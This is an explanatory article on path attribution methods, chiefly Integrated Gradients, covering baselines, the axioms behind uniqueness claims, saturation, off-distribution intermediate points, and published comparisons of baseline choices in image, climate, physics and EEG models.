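# Baselines and Intermediate Points in Path Attribution Methods

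## What is a path attribution method, and why does it need a baseline?

A path attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by assigning each input feature an attribution, a number for that feature's share of the model's output. The features might be pixel values in a photograph or facts about an insurance customer. To compute the attributions, the method starts from a reference input, called the baseline, moves gradually to the input being explained, and adds up the model's gradients along the way. The best-known path method is Integrated Gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They tested it on image classifiers, a model that grades eye disease from retinal photographs, a translation system and a network that screens molecules.

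Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.98 for "fireboat". Explaining which pixels produced that score requires a comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when we call something a cause, we imagine its absence. Someone who says that frost killed the tomatoes, for example, is comparing the garden with the same garden after a mild night. Absence is hard to represent in a neural network because every input slot must hold some number, so we cannot give it a photograph without its top-left pixel. The baseline is a stand-in for absence, often a black image for photographs and a vector of zeros for text. The problem of defining absence for a feature that always has some value is called missingness. Path methods descend from cooperative game theory, where, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) points out, the problem does not come up, because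 a player is either in a coalition or out of it.

### Why the gradient at the input is not enough

In a linear model, a feature's coefficient times its value is a sensible measure of the feature's contribution, and practitioners use these products to debug linear models. The gradient is a deep network's closest equivalent to coefficients, so an obvious first attempt at attribution is to multiply each feature's value by its gradient at the input.

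Here is a network with one feature for which this fails. ReLU is the function that returns its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Let

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

with baseline 0 and input 2. The output is 0 at the baseline, climbs with slope 1 until x = 1, and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient-based attribution gives x nothing. But x is the only feature there is, and the output went from 0 to 1.

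This flattening is called saturation, and it also occurs in full-size networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots the output of Inception V4, an image classifier with 1,000 categories, for a series of images between the baseline and a photograph. The score for the correct class rises sharply early in the series and then barely changes. A good classifier should behave roughly this way, since slightly changing the pixels of a clear photograph does not change what is in it. But saturation also means that the gradient at the photograph can be tiny for pixels that matter a great deal.

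### The path integral

The remedy is to collect gradients over the whole journey from baseline to input. Write F for the model's output (one number, such as the score for one class), x for the input and x′ for the baseline. A path γ gives a point γ(t) for every t between 0 and 1, with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x. The attribution of feature i is

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(γ(t)) · (dγᵢ/dt) dt

The first factor is how sensitive the output is to feature i at the current point on the path, and the second is how fast feature i is changing there. A feature receives attribution from the parts of the path where it changes while the output is sensitive to it.

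IG is the case where the path is a straight line, γ(t) = x′ + t(x − x′). Each feature then moves at a constant speed, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which comes out of the integral:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

A feature's attribution is its change from the baseline to the input, multiplied by the average gradient along the line between them. In the ReLU example, x changes by 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2, and x gets an attribution of 1, which equals the full increase in the output.

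Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a real network. In practice one takes the gradient at m evenly spaced points and averages:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), with k running from 1 to m

With m = 1, this is the gradient at the input, and the ReLU example gives 0. It gives 0.8 with 5 steps and 0.96 with 25. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to come within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for their translation system, which is highly non-linear.

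How does one know that m is large enough? Path methods have a property called completeness: the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The proof takes two lines. By the chain rule,

dF(γ(t))/dt = Σᵢ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(γ(t)) · (dγᵢ/dt)

and integrating both sides from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

F(x) − F(x′) = Σᵢ Aᵢ

One can run the model on the baseline and the input, compare the difference in output with the sum of the computed attributions, and add steps if the gap is large. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests judging the gap relative to the size of the output. This only checks the arithmetic. Completeness holds for any baseline, so passing the check isn't evidence that the baseline was a good one. It also doesn't prove that each attribution is accurate, because errors in different features can cancel.

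The proof of completeness needs stronger conditions than the 2017 paper assumed. Networks with ReLU or max units have kinks, where the gradient does not exist, and the paper required only that F be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show that this is too weak. Cantor's staircase function is continuous and has slope zero almost everywhere, yet it rises from 0 to 1. They prove completeness when F is Lipschitz continuous (its output changes at a bounded rate) and differentiable at almost every point of the path itself. The second condition fails for max(x₁, x₂) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the whole line lies on the kink. This would happen in a network that took the maximum of two equally bright pixels, if the baseline were black.

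### The same total, split differently

Completeness fixes the total. It leaves the division of that total among the features open, and the division depends on the path.

For F = min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1, so the attributions should sum to 1. On the straight line between the two points, x₁ is smaller than x₂, so the output follows x₁ and IG gives (1, 0). If the features change one at a time instead, raising x₁ first does nothing, because x₂ is still 0. Raising x₂ then lifts the output to 1, so x₂ gets all the credit and the attribution is (0, 1). In the other order, x₁ gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives (1/2, 1/2), which is the Shapley value, the classical rule for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this example and concede that preferring IG's answer to the Shapley value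 is "somewhat subjective".

Different paths give different attributions only because features interact. If F were a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, every path would give feature i the same credit, the change in its own function. A product is the simplest case where the path matters. For F = x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), Lerma and Lucas observe that x₁'s attribution is the area under the path and x₂'s is the area above it. The two areas always add up to 1, the area of the unit square. A straight line splits the square in half, and a curve that sags below the line shifts credit from x₁ to x₂. Deep networks contain many interactions, so the choice of path can matter a lot for them.

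*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the two endpoints and the path between them determine a model's attributions, so one can't keep the path and use a different formula. The main assumption is that a feature's credit depends only on that feature's own running contribution along the path, meaning the product inside the integral above. For a given model and feature i, the core of the proof uses a second model in which feature i makes exactly the same running contribution and every other feature makes none. The other features must then get zero credit in the second model, so by completeness feature i gets the whole change in output, which is the integral. Feature i must get the same credit in the first model because its running contribution is the same there. Such a second model need not exist if the path crosses itself,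 but it does exist for ordinary paths and a rich enough class of models.

### The axioms, and the claim that only IG satisfies them

That leaves the route. The 2017 paper argued for the straight line from axioms, that is, from properties any good attribution method ought to have. Its authors turned to axioms because they could not find an experimental test that would tell a bad attribution method apart from a badly behaved model or from unnatural test data. Besides completeness, the axioms are:

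- Sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. A companion axiom, often called dummy, says that a feature on which the function does not depend at all gets zero.
- Implementation invariance. Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however differently their engineers wired them.
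- Linearity. If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry. If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

The plain gradient violates sensitivity, as the ReLU example shows. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two earlier methods that pass scores backwards through the network layer by layer, violate implementation invariance.

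Sundararajan and colleagues then claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that IG is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry. If both claims held, anyone who accepted the axioms would have to choose IG, but neither holds as stated.

Path methods came from economics, where they were used to divide the cost of a joint project among the parties making demands on it. Here F is the cost of meeting those demands. Aumann and Shapley's 1974 rule scales all the demands up together from zero and charges each party its marginal cost along the way. This is IG with a baseline of zero. In 2004, Eric Friedman proved that axioms like the ones above lead to path methods for such problems, and the 2017 paper uses his theorem.

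Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, examined Friedman's assumptions. In his setting, more demand never lowers the cost, and nobody's share of the bill is negative. Neither assumption holds for neural networks, whose outputs can fall as well as rise, and without them his conclusion fails. For example, let F = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), and take the path from (0, 0) to (0, 1) to (1, 1) to (1, 0). The second leg attributes 1 to x₁ and the third attributes −1 to x₂, so the attributions are (1, −1). They sum to zero, as completeness requires, and the other axioms listed for this step also hold. But x₂ gets a negative attribution even though it has the same value in the baseline and the input, and raising either feature never lowers the output anywhere in the square. Friedman's theorem is about averages of monotone paths,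 on which no feature ever reverses direction. A monotone path would keep x₂ at 0 and attribute nothing to it, so no average of such paths could produce these attributions.

A path with detours can give even more extreme attributions. With the input at (1, 1), Lundstrom and colleagues consider a path that goes clockwise around the edge of the square n times before following the diagonal. The attributions are (0.5 + n, 0.5 − n), so three laps give (3.5, −2.5), which still sum to 1.

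They repair the theorem by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no feature get a negative attribution if moving features from their baseline values towards their input values never lowers the output. With this axiom added, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the weighted averages of monotone path methods. Methods whose paths double back also satisfy completeness, but the theorem doesn't cover them. *GRALIS* (2026), a paper on combining path methods with Shapley values, restates this limit. The repaired theorem doesn't single out IG, because it allows all three splits of the min example.

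Lerma and Lucas found a gap in the second step, which was supposed to narrow the choice to the straight line. The symmetry axiom applies only when the two features have equal values at both ends of the path. A method can therefore use the straight line in those cases, use a different path in all others, and still count as symmetry-preserving. The axiom doesn't cover the min example, because the input values are 1 and 3, even though min treats its arguments alike. Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines because of it. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that the straight line is the only valid choice, as a uniqueness theorem would.

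*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that IG is the only monotone path method that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and the model is adjusted to match. The two axioms determine the path because each feature can be rescaled separately so that its baseline value is 0 and its input value is 1. Symmetry then applies to every pair of features, so a monotone path must move them all in step along the diagonal. Undoing the rescaling turns the diagonal into the straight line from baseline to input, which is the path IG uses.

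The same paper gives other derivations of IG that do not assume a path method. One starts from products of powers. Let F be (x₁ − x′₁)¹⁰⁰(x₂ − x′₂), and let both features be 2 above their baselines, so there are 2¹⁰¹ units of credit to divide. The Shapley value gives each feature half. IG gives x₁ a share of 100/101, in proportion to the number of times it appears as a factor in the product. Requiring this proportional division for all such products, and requiring attributions to behave continuously as polynomials approximate a smooth model, leads to IG. Another derivation replaces symmetry with the requirement that if one feature's gradient is at least as large as another's everywhere between baseline and input, its attribution per unit of change must be at least as large too.

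These theorems seem sound, and they show what a user gives up by leaving the straight line. How much that matters depends on the data. Unit invariance is hard to argue against for a table of temperatures, incomes and blood pressures. It is less obviously useful for an image, where all pixels share one scale and nobody converts a single pixel into other units. A path that adapts its shape to each input will usually violate it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best attribution method, and they expect that other reasonable properties would rule out IG.

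These theorems don't determine which baseline to use. Each takes x′ as given, alongside the input and the model, and holds for any x′. IG from a black image, a white image or random noise satisfies the same axioms, but the three can give different attributions for the same prediction. The cost-sharing problem has an obvious baseline, where nobody demands anything and the cost is zero, but a photograph has no such natural zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions of this kind, and that studies should report the reference and the path along with the attributions.

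### Inputs unlike the training data

A second gap concerns the points between the baseline and the input. A model learns from examples drawn from a probability distribution, called the data distribution. Inputs that are very improbable under this distribution are off-distribution, and training does not guarantee how the model will behave on them. For images, nearly every arrangement of pixel values looks like static, and researchers commonly assume that real photographs lie on or near a thin, curved region of the input space, called the data manifold. A straight line between two points on this manifold generally leaves it.

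In their 2017 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues raised a version of this worry about a rival method, the Shapley value. Computing it involves switching features from baseline to input one after another, so halfway through, an image has some pixels from the photograph and the rest from the baseline. They warned that some of these mixtures may be very different from anything the network saw in training, and speculated that the attributions could contain artifacts as a result. They did not apply the warning to IG, but IG's intermediate points are also mixtures, in which every pixel is part photograph and part baseline, in the same proportion across the image. And because of saturation, the network's output may rise mostly early on the path, as it did for Inception V4, while the image is still mostly baseline.

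## How does the baseline change the attribution?

The baseline x′ enters the IG formula in two places. It sets the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which multiplies the integral of the gradients, and it sets the start of the line along which those gradients are computed. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, call the first part the delta and the second the cumulated gradients. Changing the baseline can change the attribution through either part or both.

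In a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the attribution of feature i is its coefficient times the difference between its input and baseline values, wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). For F = 2x₁ + 3x₂ at the input (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives attributions of (2, 3), and a baseline of (2, 0) gives (−2, 3). The sign for x₁ changes because a value of 1 raises the output compared with 0 but lowers it compared with 2. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, use the linear case to argue that attribution itself requires a baseline, whether or not the model is a neural network. Taking coefficient times value as a feature's contribution implicitly sets the baseline to zero.

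The second part comes into play when features interact. Take F = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the gradient for each feature is the value of the other. The output is 0 at all three of these baselines:

| Baseline | Average gradient for x₁ | Average gradient for x₂ | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | (1/2, 1/2) |
| (0.5, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 | (1/4, 3/4) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1/2 | (1, 0) |

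Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0) halves the distance x₁ travels, which halves its credit. The distance for x₂ stays the same, but its credit rises to 3/4 because x₁ is now at least 0.5 along the whole line, which makes the output more sensitive to x₂.

Choosing a baseline where the model's output is close to zero, as is commonly recommended, lets the attributions account for nearly all of the prediction, but it doesn't determine how the credit is divided among the features. All three baselines in the table meet this criterion equally well, yet x₂ gets three quarters of the credit with one and none with another.

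How far can the attributions move when the baseline moves? Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, prove a bound for smooth models. They state it for one particular baseline, but the argument works for any x′. If the baseline moves a distance δ away from x′, the vector of attributions moves by at most

(G + L‖x − x′‖/2) · δ

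where G bounds the size of the gradient's components and L bounds how fast the gradient changes from point to point. The G term comes from the change in the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The L term comes from the change in where the gradients are collected, and it vanishes for a linear model. Its factor of 1/2 arises because the old and new lines start δ apart and meet at the input, so they are δ/2 apart on average.

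This suggests that a small change to the baseline changes the attribution only slightly, at least for models whose gradient changes gradually. Plain ReLU networks are an exception because their gradient can jump. But switching to one of the usual alternative baselines is a large change. For example, a black image and a white image are as far apart as two valid images can be.

### Features that match the baseline

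If a feature has the same value in the input and the baseline, the difference is zero, so the attribution is too, whatever the gradients are. With a black baseline, black pixels get no credit even when they make up the object in the photograph. Nearly black pixels get little credit unless their gradients are very large.

A baseline is partly meant to keep absent features from getting credit. This causes problems when the value that stands for absence is also a meaningful measurement. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's record shows a level of 0, which would be fatal, and a doctor explains the model's warning with a baseline of all zeros, blood sugar gets an attribution of exactly 0 because it equals the baseline value.

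Real data contain less extreme versions of this. Manometry records pressure along the oesophagus during swallowing, and Geiger and colleagues point out that some disorders appear as missing pressure, which the image encodes as low intensity. A black baseline therefore matches the input in the region that shows the disease. Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) note in *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* that rotation angles in particle physics run from −π to π, so an angle of 0 is a specific orientation. Some other features in their data can't take the value 0.

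Researchers can also use this property. *Brain-PACE* (2026) describes a network that takes two MRI scans of the same person and predicts how much time passed between them. It uses the earlier scan as the baseline for the later one, so that unchanged brain regions get zero attribution and the map shows only change. This design is sensible, but zero attribution doesn't mean that a region is irrelevant to the prediction. In the last row of the table above, x₂ gets zero attribution because it starts at 1 and stays there, yet if it were 0, changing x₁ would have no effect. An unchanged brain region could likewise affect how the network responds to a changed one.

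### What the common baselines assume

A black baseline treats darkness as the absence of information, so it suits a bright object against a dark background but misses dark objects. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) also observe in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* that a completely black image is a statistical outlier for most trained networks. A white baseline misses white objects, but it is arguably the better choice for a scanned page, where the ink carries the information. Any other single-colour baseline likewise misses pixels of its own colour.

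A random noise baseline avoids singling out one colour by assuming that a missing pixel could have had any value. In a single random image, some baseline pixels will happen to be close in value to the photograph's pixels, and those pixels of the photograph receive less credit, which leaves speckles in the map. Averaging over many draws reduces this. There is also a systematic bias, because a uniformly random baseline pixel differs from a pixel of brightness v, on a scale from 0 to 1, by (v² + (1 − v)²)/2 on average. This is 1/2 for black and white pixels and 1/4 for mid-grey ones, so in a single draw the difference factor tends to be larger for the extremes. A variant adds Gaussian noise to the photograph itself, which also requires choosing the amount of noise.

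A blurred copy of the photograph represents missing information as missing fine detail, which matches how people think of an image becoming unrecognisable. But blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so a pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes and gets little credit, while edges and texture get more. The inside of a large, evenly coloured object can therefore vanish from the map, much as a black object does under a black baseline. The width of the blur determines which details are removed.

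A mean baseline treats an ordinary value as uninformative. For images it can be one flat colour, the average of each colour channel, or a pixel-by-pixel average of many images. *Contrastive self-supervised learning for neurodegenerative disorder classification* uses the average brain scan of a cognitively normal group. Attributions then explain how an input differs from the average, and a feature at its average value gets zero attribution. This can mislead too, since a normal reading may be why a model rules out a disease. The average may also be an impossible input. If half the patients in a dataset smoke, the mean patient has a smoking value of 0.5.

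The maximum-distance baseline addresses the problem of matching values by giving each pixel the valid value furthest from its value in the photograph, so bright pixels become black and dark ones white. Every pixel is at least half the brightness range away from its baseline. But the result is a harsh negative of the photograph in which the shapes can still be recognisable, so it hardly represents absence. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* criticises it on these grounds.

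### How the maps differ for one image classifier

That article compared baselines on four ImageNet photographs that Inception V4 classified correctly with high confidence. With a black baseline, the IG map for a killer whale left out the black parts of the animal. Using another colour from a photograph as the baseline removed pixels of that colour from the map, even if they belonged to the main object. Blurred images, Gaussian noise and samples of training images gave maps that seemed to highlight the objects reasonably well.

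The authors warn against choosing a baseline this way. Four images are very few, and a map that highlights the object may not show what the network relied on. One of their maps for a goldfinch highlighted the green background. This may not be an error, because a classifier could well have learned that goldfinches appear among leaves. A person looking at the map can't tell whether the background is highlighted because of the baseline or because the model used it.

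### Shifted inputs and blacked-out patches

A baseline of zeros isn't always neutral. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constant terms in the network's first layer to cancel the shift. The resulting network had the same weights, gradients and predictions as the original, but IG with a baseline of zeros gave different maps for the two networks because zeros are a black image in the first encoding and a white one in the second. The maps agreed when the baseline was set to the lowest pixel value in the data, which is black in both encodings.

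The authors then added a checkered pattern to every image instead of a constant, and again changed the network to compensate. Both baselines now failed, and the checkered pattern appeared in the attribution map of a digit. The authors concluded that someone could deliberately manipulate explanations this way.

If the baseline shifts with the data, the differences between them and the gradients stay the same, and so do IG's attributions. Kindermans and colleagues got different maps because their baselines did not follow the shift, so the experiment is less damaging to IG than it sounds. The practical lesson is to define a baseline by what it depicts and then work out its numbers. This matters because many pipelines standardise their inputs by subtracting the average, which turns a vector of zeros into a mean baseline. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues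 (2026) standardise inputs this way for a network that forecasts a simple chaotic weather model with two lobes of typical states. A vector of zeros there is the average state, which the system may rarely or never visit. They also distinguish methods that let the user choose a baseline from methods with one built in, such as multiplying the gradient by the input. Kindermans and colleagues found that this product also changed under the shift.

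In the second experiment, described in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded the predictions of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. As more patches went black, the predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton". With a quarter of the image blacked out, most predictions had little to do with the photograph. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. A grid of black squares looks something like a crossword, so the network was apparently classifying the pattern of black patches.

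Jain and colleagues then tested LIME, an attribution method that switches patches off and on and records the effect. They generated explanations with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed hardly more than random ones would. The problem disappeared with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches and can leave some out.

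They did not test IG, and only part of their result applies to it. IG fades the whole image in at once, so its intermediate points have no grid of black squares. IG also can't leave patches out, because a patch is either present or absent, which gives the path no intermediate points. But with IG too, the network can treat a black region as evidence for something, and the choice of fill colour can determine the explanation.

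### Measurements in applied work

Climate science offers the clearest worked case. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a small network on simulated maps of yearly surface temperature. From one map, the network estimates the global mean temperature averaged over many simulations, which filters out natural fluctuations such as El Niño. For a simulated map of 2022 it predicted 15.4°C, and they explained that one prediction with IG from four baselines:

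| Baseline | Output at baseline | Sum of attributions | Where the attribution is largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | about 0°C | 15.4°C | Between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

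The Himalayas matter a great deal for explaining why 2022 is warmer than the nineteenth century, but not much for explaining why the planet isn't at freezing point. Much of the deep tropics shows the opposite pattern. Mamalakis and colleagues see this as an opportunity, because researchers can use each baseline to answer a different scientific question. They also ran Deep SHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values, and got almost identical maps whenever the baseline was the same, so for this network the baseline mattered far more than the choice between the two methods. They suggest that the methods agree because the network is simple and the task is nearly linear. If so, most of the variation between baselines comes from the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

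In the particle-physics study, Bardhan and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out simulated collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy quark. They compared a zero baseline with averages over 200 background collisions, the ordinary events from which the classifier has to separate the signal. Total transverse momentum ranked first with every baseline. The lepton's momentum and the missing energy, which physicists would expect to stand out in the signal, did not reach the top ranks with the zero baseline. They then retrained the classifier on only the k highest-ranked features, and rankings from the averaged baselines gave better accuracy until k reached about 15. This is decent evidence that the features ranked highest with the averaged baselines were more useful, though a feature can be useful to a retrained classifier without having mattered to the original one.

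Some studies found that the choice of baseline had little effect on the attributions. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, explained a network that detects depression from recordings of brain activity in 140 people. Their ranking of the 19 electrodes was largely the same with a zero baseline as with an alternative, which they describe in one place as Gaussian noise and in another as specific to each subject. Two features of the set-up make this stability more likely. They averaged absolute attributions over time and over people before ranking the electrodes, which hides differences between individual maps. They had also standardised the recordings, so the zero signal and noise with the training data's mean are centred on the same values. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic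 markers* (2025) also found that attributions for a text classifier depended only weakly on the baseline.

For image classifiers, the reported effects range from large to negligible. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored IG on 500 ImageNet photographs with DiffID, which subtracts the deletion test result from the insertion test result, so higher is better. IG scored 0.156 with a baseline of zeros, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred image, so changing the baseline alone nearly doubled the score. The paper's own method, which takes a different path, scored 0.345, 0.325 and 0.314 with the same baselines. Its lead over IG therefore shrinks from 0.189 with zeros to 0.010 with the blurred image. If the paper had tested only zeros, the whole lead would have seemed to come from the path, although IG can get most of that gain from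 a better baseline.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested twelve baselines with a variant of IG and found that their effects varied between networks with no consistent pattern. On EVA-02, a vision transformer, five constant-colour baselines had nearly identical deletion scores, between 0.5368 and 0.5381 (lower is better), although similar scores don't imply similar maps. A baseline made by shuffling windows of the image had the worst deletion score of the twelve, 0.6587, but the best score on AIC, an insertion-style metric.

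## How can a baseline be chosen?

If no baseline is best across networks, the choice has to start from what the user wants to know. The baseline specifies what the input is compared with. Higgs and colleagues consider an explicit baseline an advantage because it makes the question clear. Researchers have proposed several rules for choosing a baseline. Each implies a particular question, and the rules differ greatly in how much computation they need and how realistic the resulting baselines are.

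### A prediction with no preference

The common advice to choose a baseline where the model's score is near zero comes from the 2017 paper on IG. This rule requires the least computation, since checking a candidate takes one run of the model. The attributions then explain why the model gives the input its score rather than a score near zero.

Nearly every input meets the requirement that a baseline have a near-zero score for the class being explained. In a classifier with 1,000 categories, a photograph of a cat has a near-zero score for "fireboat". So does a black image, even if the network confidently classifies it as something else.

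The rule also needs an output for which zero means "nothing". *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) uses object detectors as a counterexample. They output the coordinates of a box around each object. A black image doesn't bring these coordinates to zero, and a coordinate of zero would only be another position. The paper concludes that the rule is wrong and that users should choose the baseline from the inputs alone. In its view, any input will do, provided users read the attribution as explaining the difference from that baseline. This is correct as far as completeness is concerned, but it doesn't help users decide which input to choose.

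Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, gives the idea of neutrality a more precise form. Black images and noise look uninformative to people, Tan argues, but what matters is whether they are uninformative to the model. Tan measures this by the entropy of the predicted class probabilities p₁, …, p_C:

H = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

The maximum-entropy baseline is the input for which the model's output has the highest entropy. Entropy reaches its maximum, log C, when the model assigns equal probability to all C classes. To find the baseline, one starts from an image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels in the direction that raises the entropy. This search is done once per model, and the same baseline is used for every prediction. The attributions then explain why the model predicted a particular class rather than assigning all classes equal probability.

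Tan tested the idea on small artificial datasets in which only certain features determined the label, so the correct explanation was known. For each trained network, Tan tried every baseline that gives all features the same value. The value that produced the most accurate attributions was nearly at the peak of the entropy curve. The correct explanation is not known for MNIST digits, so Tan compared attributions with a combination of maps from several attribution methods. For two networks, the best value again almost matched the entropy peak. For two others, whose peaks were far from zero, the best value moved towards the peak but matched it less closely. These results are decent evidence that entropy is a better guide than the number zero, but weaker evidence for the full method, because the experiments covered only single-valued baselines and the MNIST tests measured accuracy by agreement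 with other attribution methods.

The full method usually does not determine a unique baseline, a problem that is hidden when the search is limited to single-valued baselines. Making 1,000 probabilities equal imposes 999 conditions, but a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values to adjust. If any image meets these conditions, a vast number usually do, and the search returns whichever one it happens to reach. The choice matters because baselines with identical outputs can lead to very different attributions, as the x₁x₂ example in the previous section showed. H also does not favour natural images, so the search may return a pattern unlike any photograph.

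One way to narrow the family of baselines is to prefer those close to the input. *Best of both worlds* (2021) includes such a baseline for a network's hidden activations, which balances entropy against distance from the activations being explained. Tan would object because a baseline built from the input carries information about it.

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) also uses the uniform prediction as its reference. It alters the photograph in steps that bring the prediction closer to uniform, and takes the final image as the baseline. This process can end before the prediction is uniform. The attributions then explain the change from that final image, so users need to check how neutral it is as well as completeness. Each step involves solving a large system of equations, although a variant that groups all the other classes together avoids most of that computation.

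### The nearest undecided case

With two classes, entropy is highest where each has a probability of 1/2. These inputs form the model's decision boundary, and Morasso and colleagues look for baselines there. Their attributions explain what separates an input from the nearest case on which the model is undecided. Their algorithm, Informed Baseline Search, works as follows:

1. Start from a data point and compute p, the predicted probability of one of the two classes.
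2. Pick a random training example from the class that the model currently considers less likely.
3. Move towards that example by a fraction |p − 0.5| of the distance. At p = 0.9, for instance, move 40% of the way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with p recomputed each time, until p is as close to 0.5 as required.
5. Run the search many times to collect boundary points, and use the one nearest to the input as the baseline.

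The search needs no gradients, only repeated runs of the model and a pool of examples from both classes. An optional factor shrinks later steps to keep the search from cycling. The paper proves that the search can halt only on the boundary, but not that it always gets there. If the steps shrink too fast, the search could stall before reaching the boundary.

Morasso and colleagues call a baseline optimal if it is the closest point to the input that lies both on the boundary and within the data distribution. They require the closest point so that the path doesn't cross the boundary again. In one of their examples, the line from a distant boundary point passes into the other class and back, and the gradient peaks at both crossings. The output is 0.5 at both ends of this detour, so the detour adds nothing to the total, but it can give positive credit to some features and negative credit to others.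 Choosing the nearest boundary point rules this out, since any second crossing on the line would be nearer still. The algorithm finds only the nearest of the points it has sampled, so the guarantee is approximate.

In their experiments, attributions from the nearest boundary point were all positive, while those from distant points had mixed signs. The authors take this as a mark of quality. A linear model suggests a less flattering explanation. Let F(x) = w·x + b be the log-odds of the predicted class, so that the boundary is where F = 0. The nearest boundary point is x′ = x − F(x)w/‖w‖², and the attribution of feature i is

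wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) = F(x) · wᵢ²/‖w‖²

A square can't be negative, so every attribution is positive or zero whenever the model favours the class. The shares are also the same for every input. With weights of 2 and 3, feature 1 always gets 4/13 of the credit and feature 2 always gets 9/13, whether x₁ or x₂ has the extreme value. The baseline moves with the input in a way that hides which feature is unusual. Curved boundaries make the shares vary, but the tendency towards positive signs comes from the choice of baseline and isn't evidence that the attributions are accurate. The paper itself recommends inspecting the differences xᵢ − x′ᵢ and the gradients separately.

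Morasso and colleagues require a boundary point to be a realistic input too, but their first two conditions are hard to meet together. When a model separates two classes well, it is undecided on few real examples. Projections of their data show the baselines lying in the gaps between the class clusters. Each step of the search also blends the current point with a training example, so the result is a weighted average of real inputs. For photographs, this would look like a multiple exposure. Such a baseline is probably closer to the data than a black image, but it needn't be an input that ever occurs.

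The evidence comes entirely from synthetic data: three datasets with two or three features, and 2,500 simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 features carried information. On the two-feature datasets, the sampled points matched the boundary found by SplineCAM, a program that computes it exactly, which supports the claim that the search finds the boundary. It is still unknown whether the resulting explanations are better on real data, and the extension to more than two classes also remains open.

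### Averaging over a reference distribution

A user who can't justify any single baseline can average over many, drawn from a reference distribution D. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes this method, expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues introduced. With p_D for the density of D, the attribution is

EGᵢ = ∫ IGᵢ(x, x′) · p_D(x′) dx′

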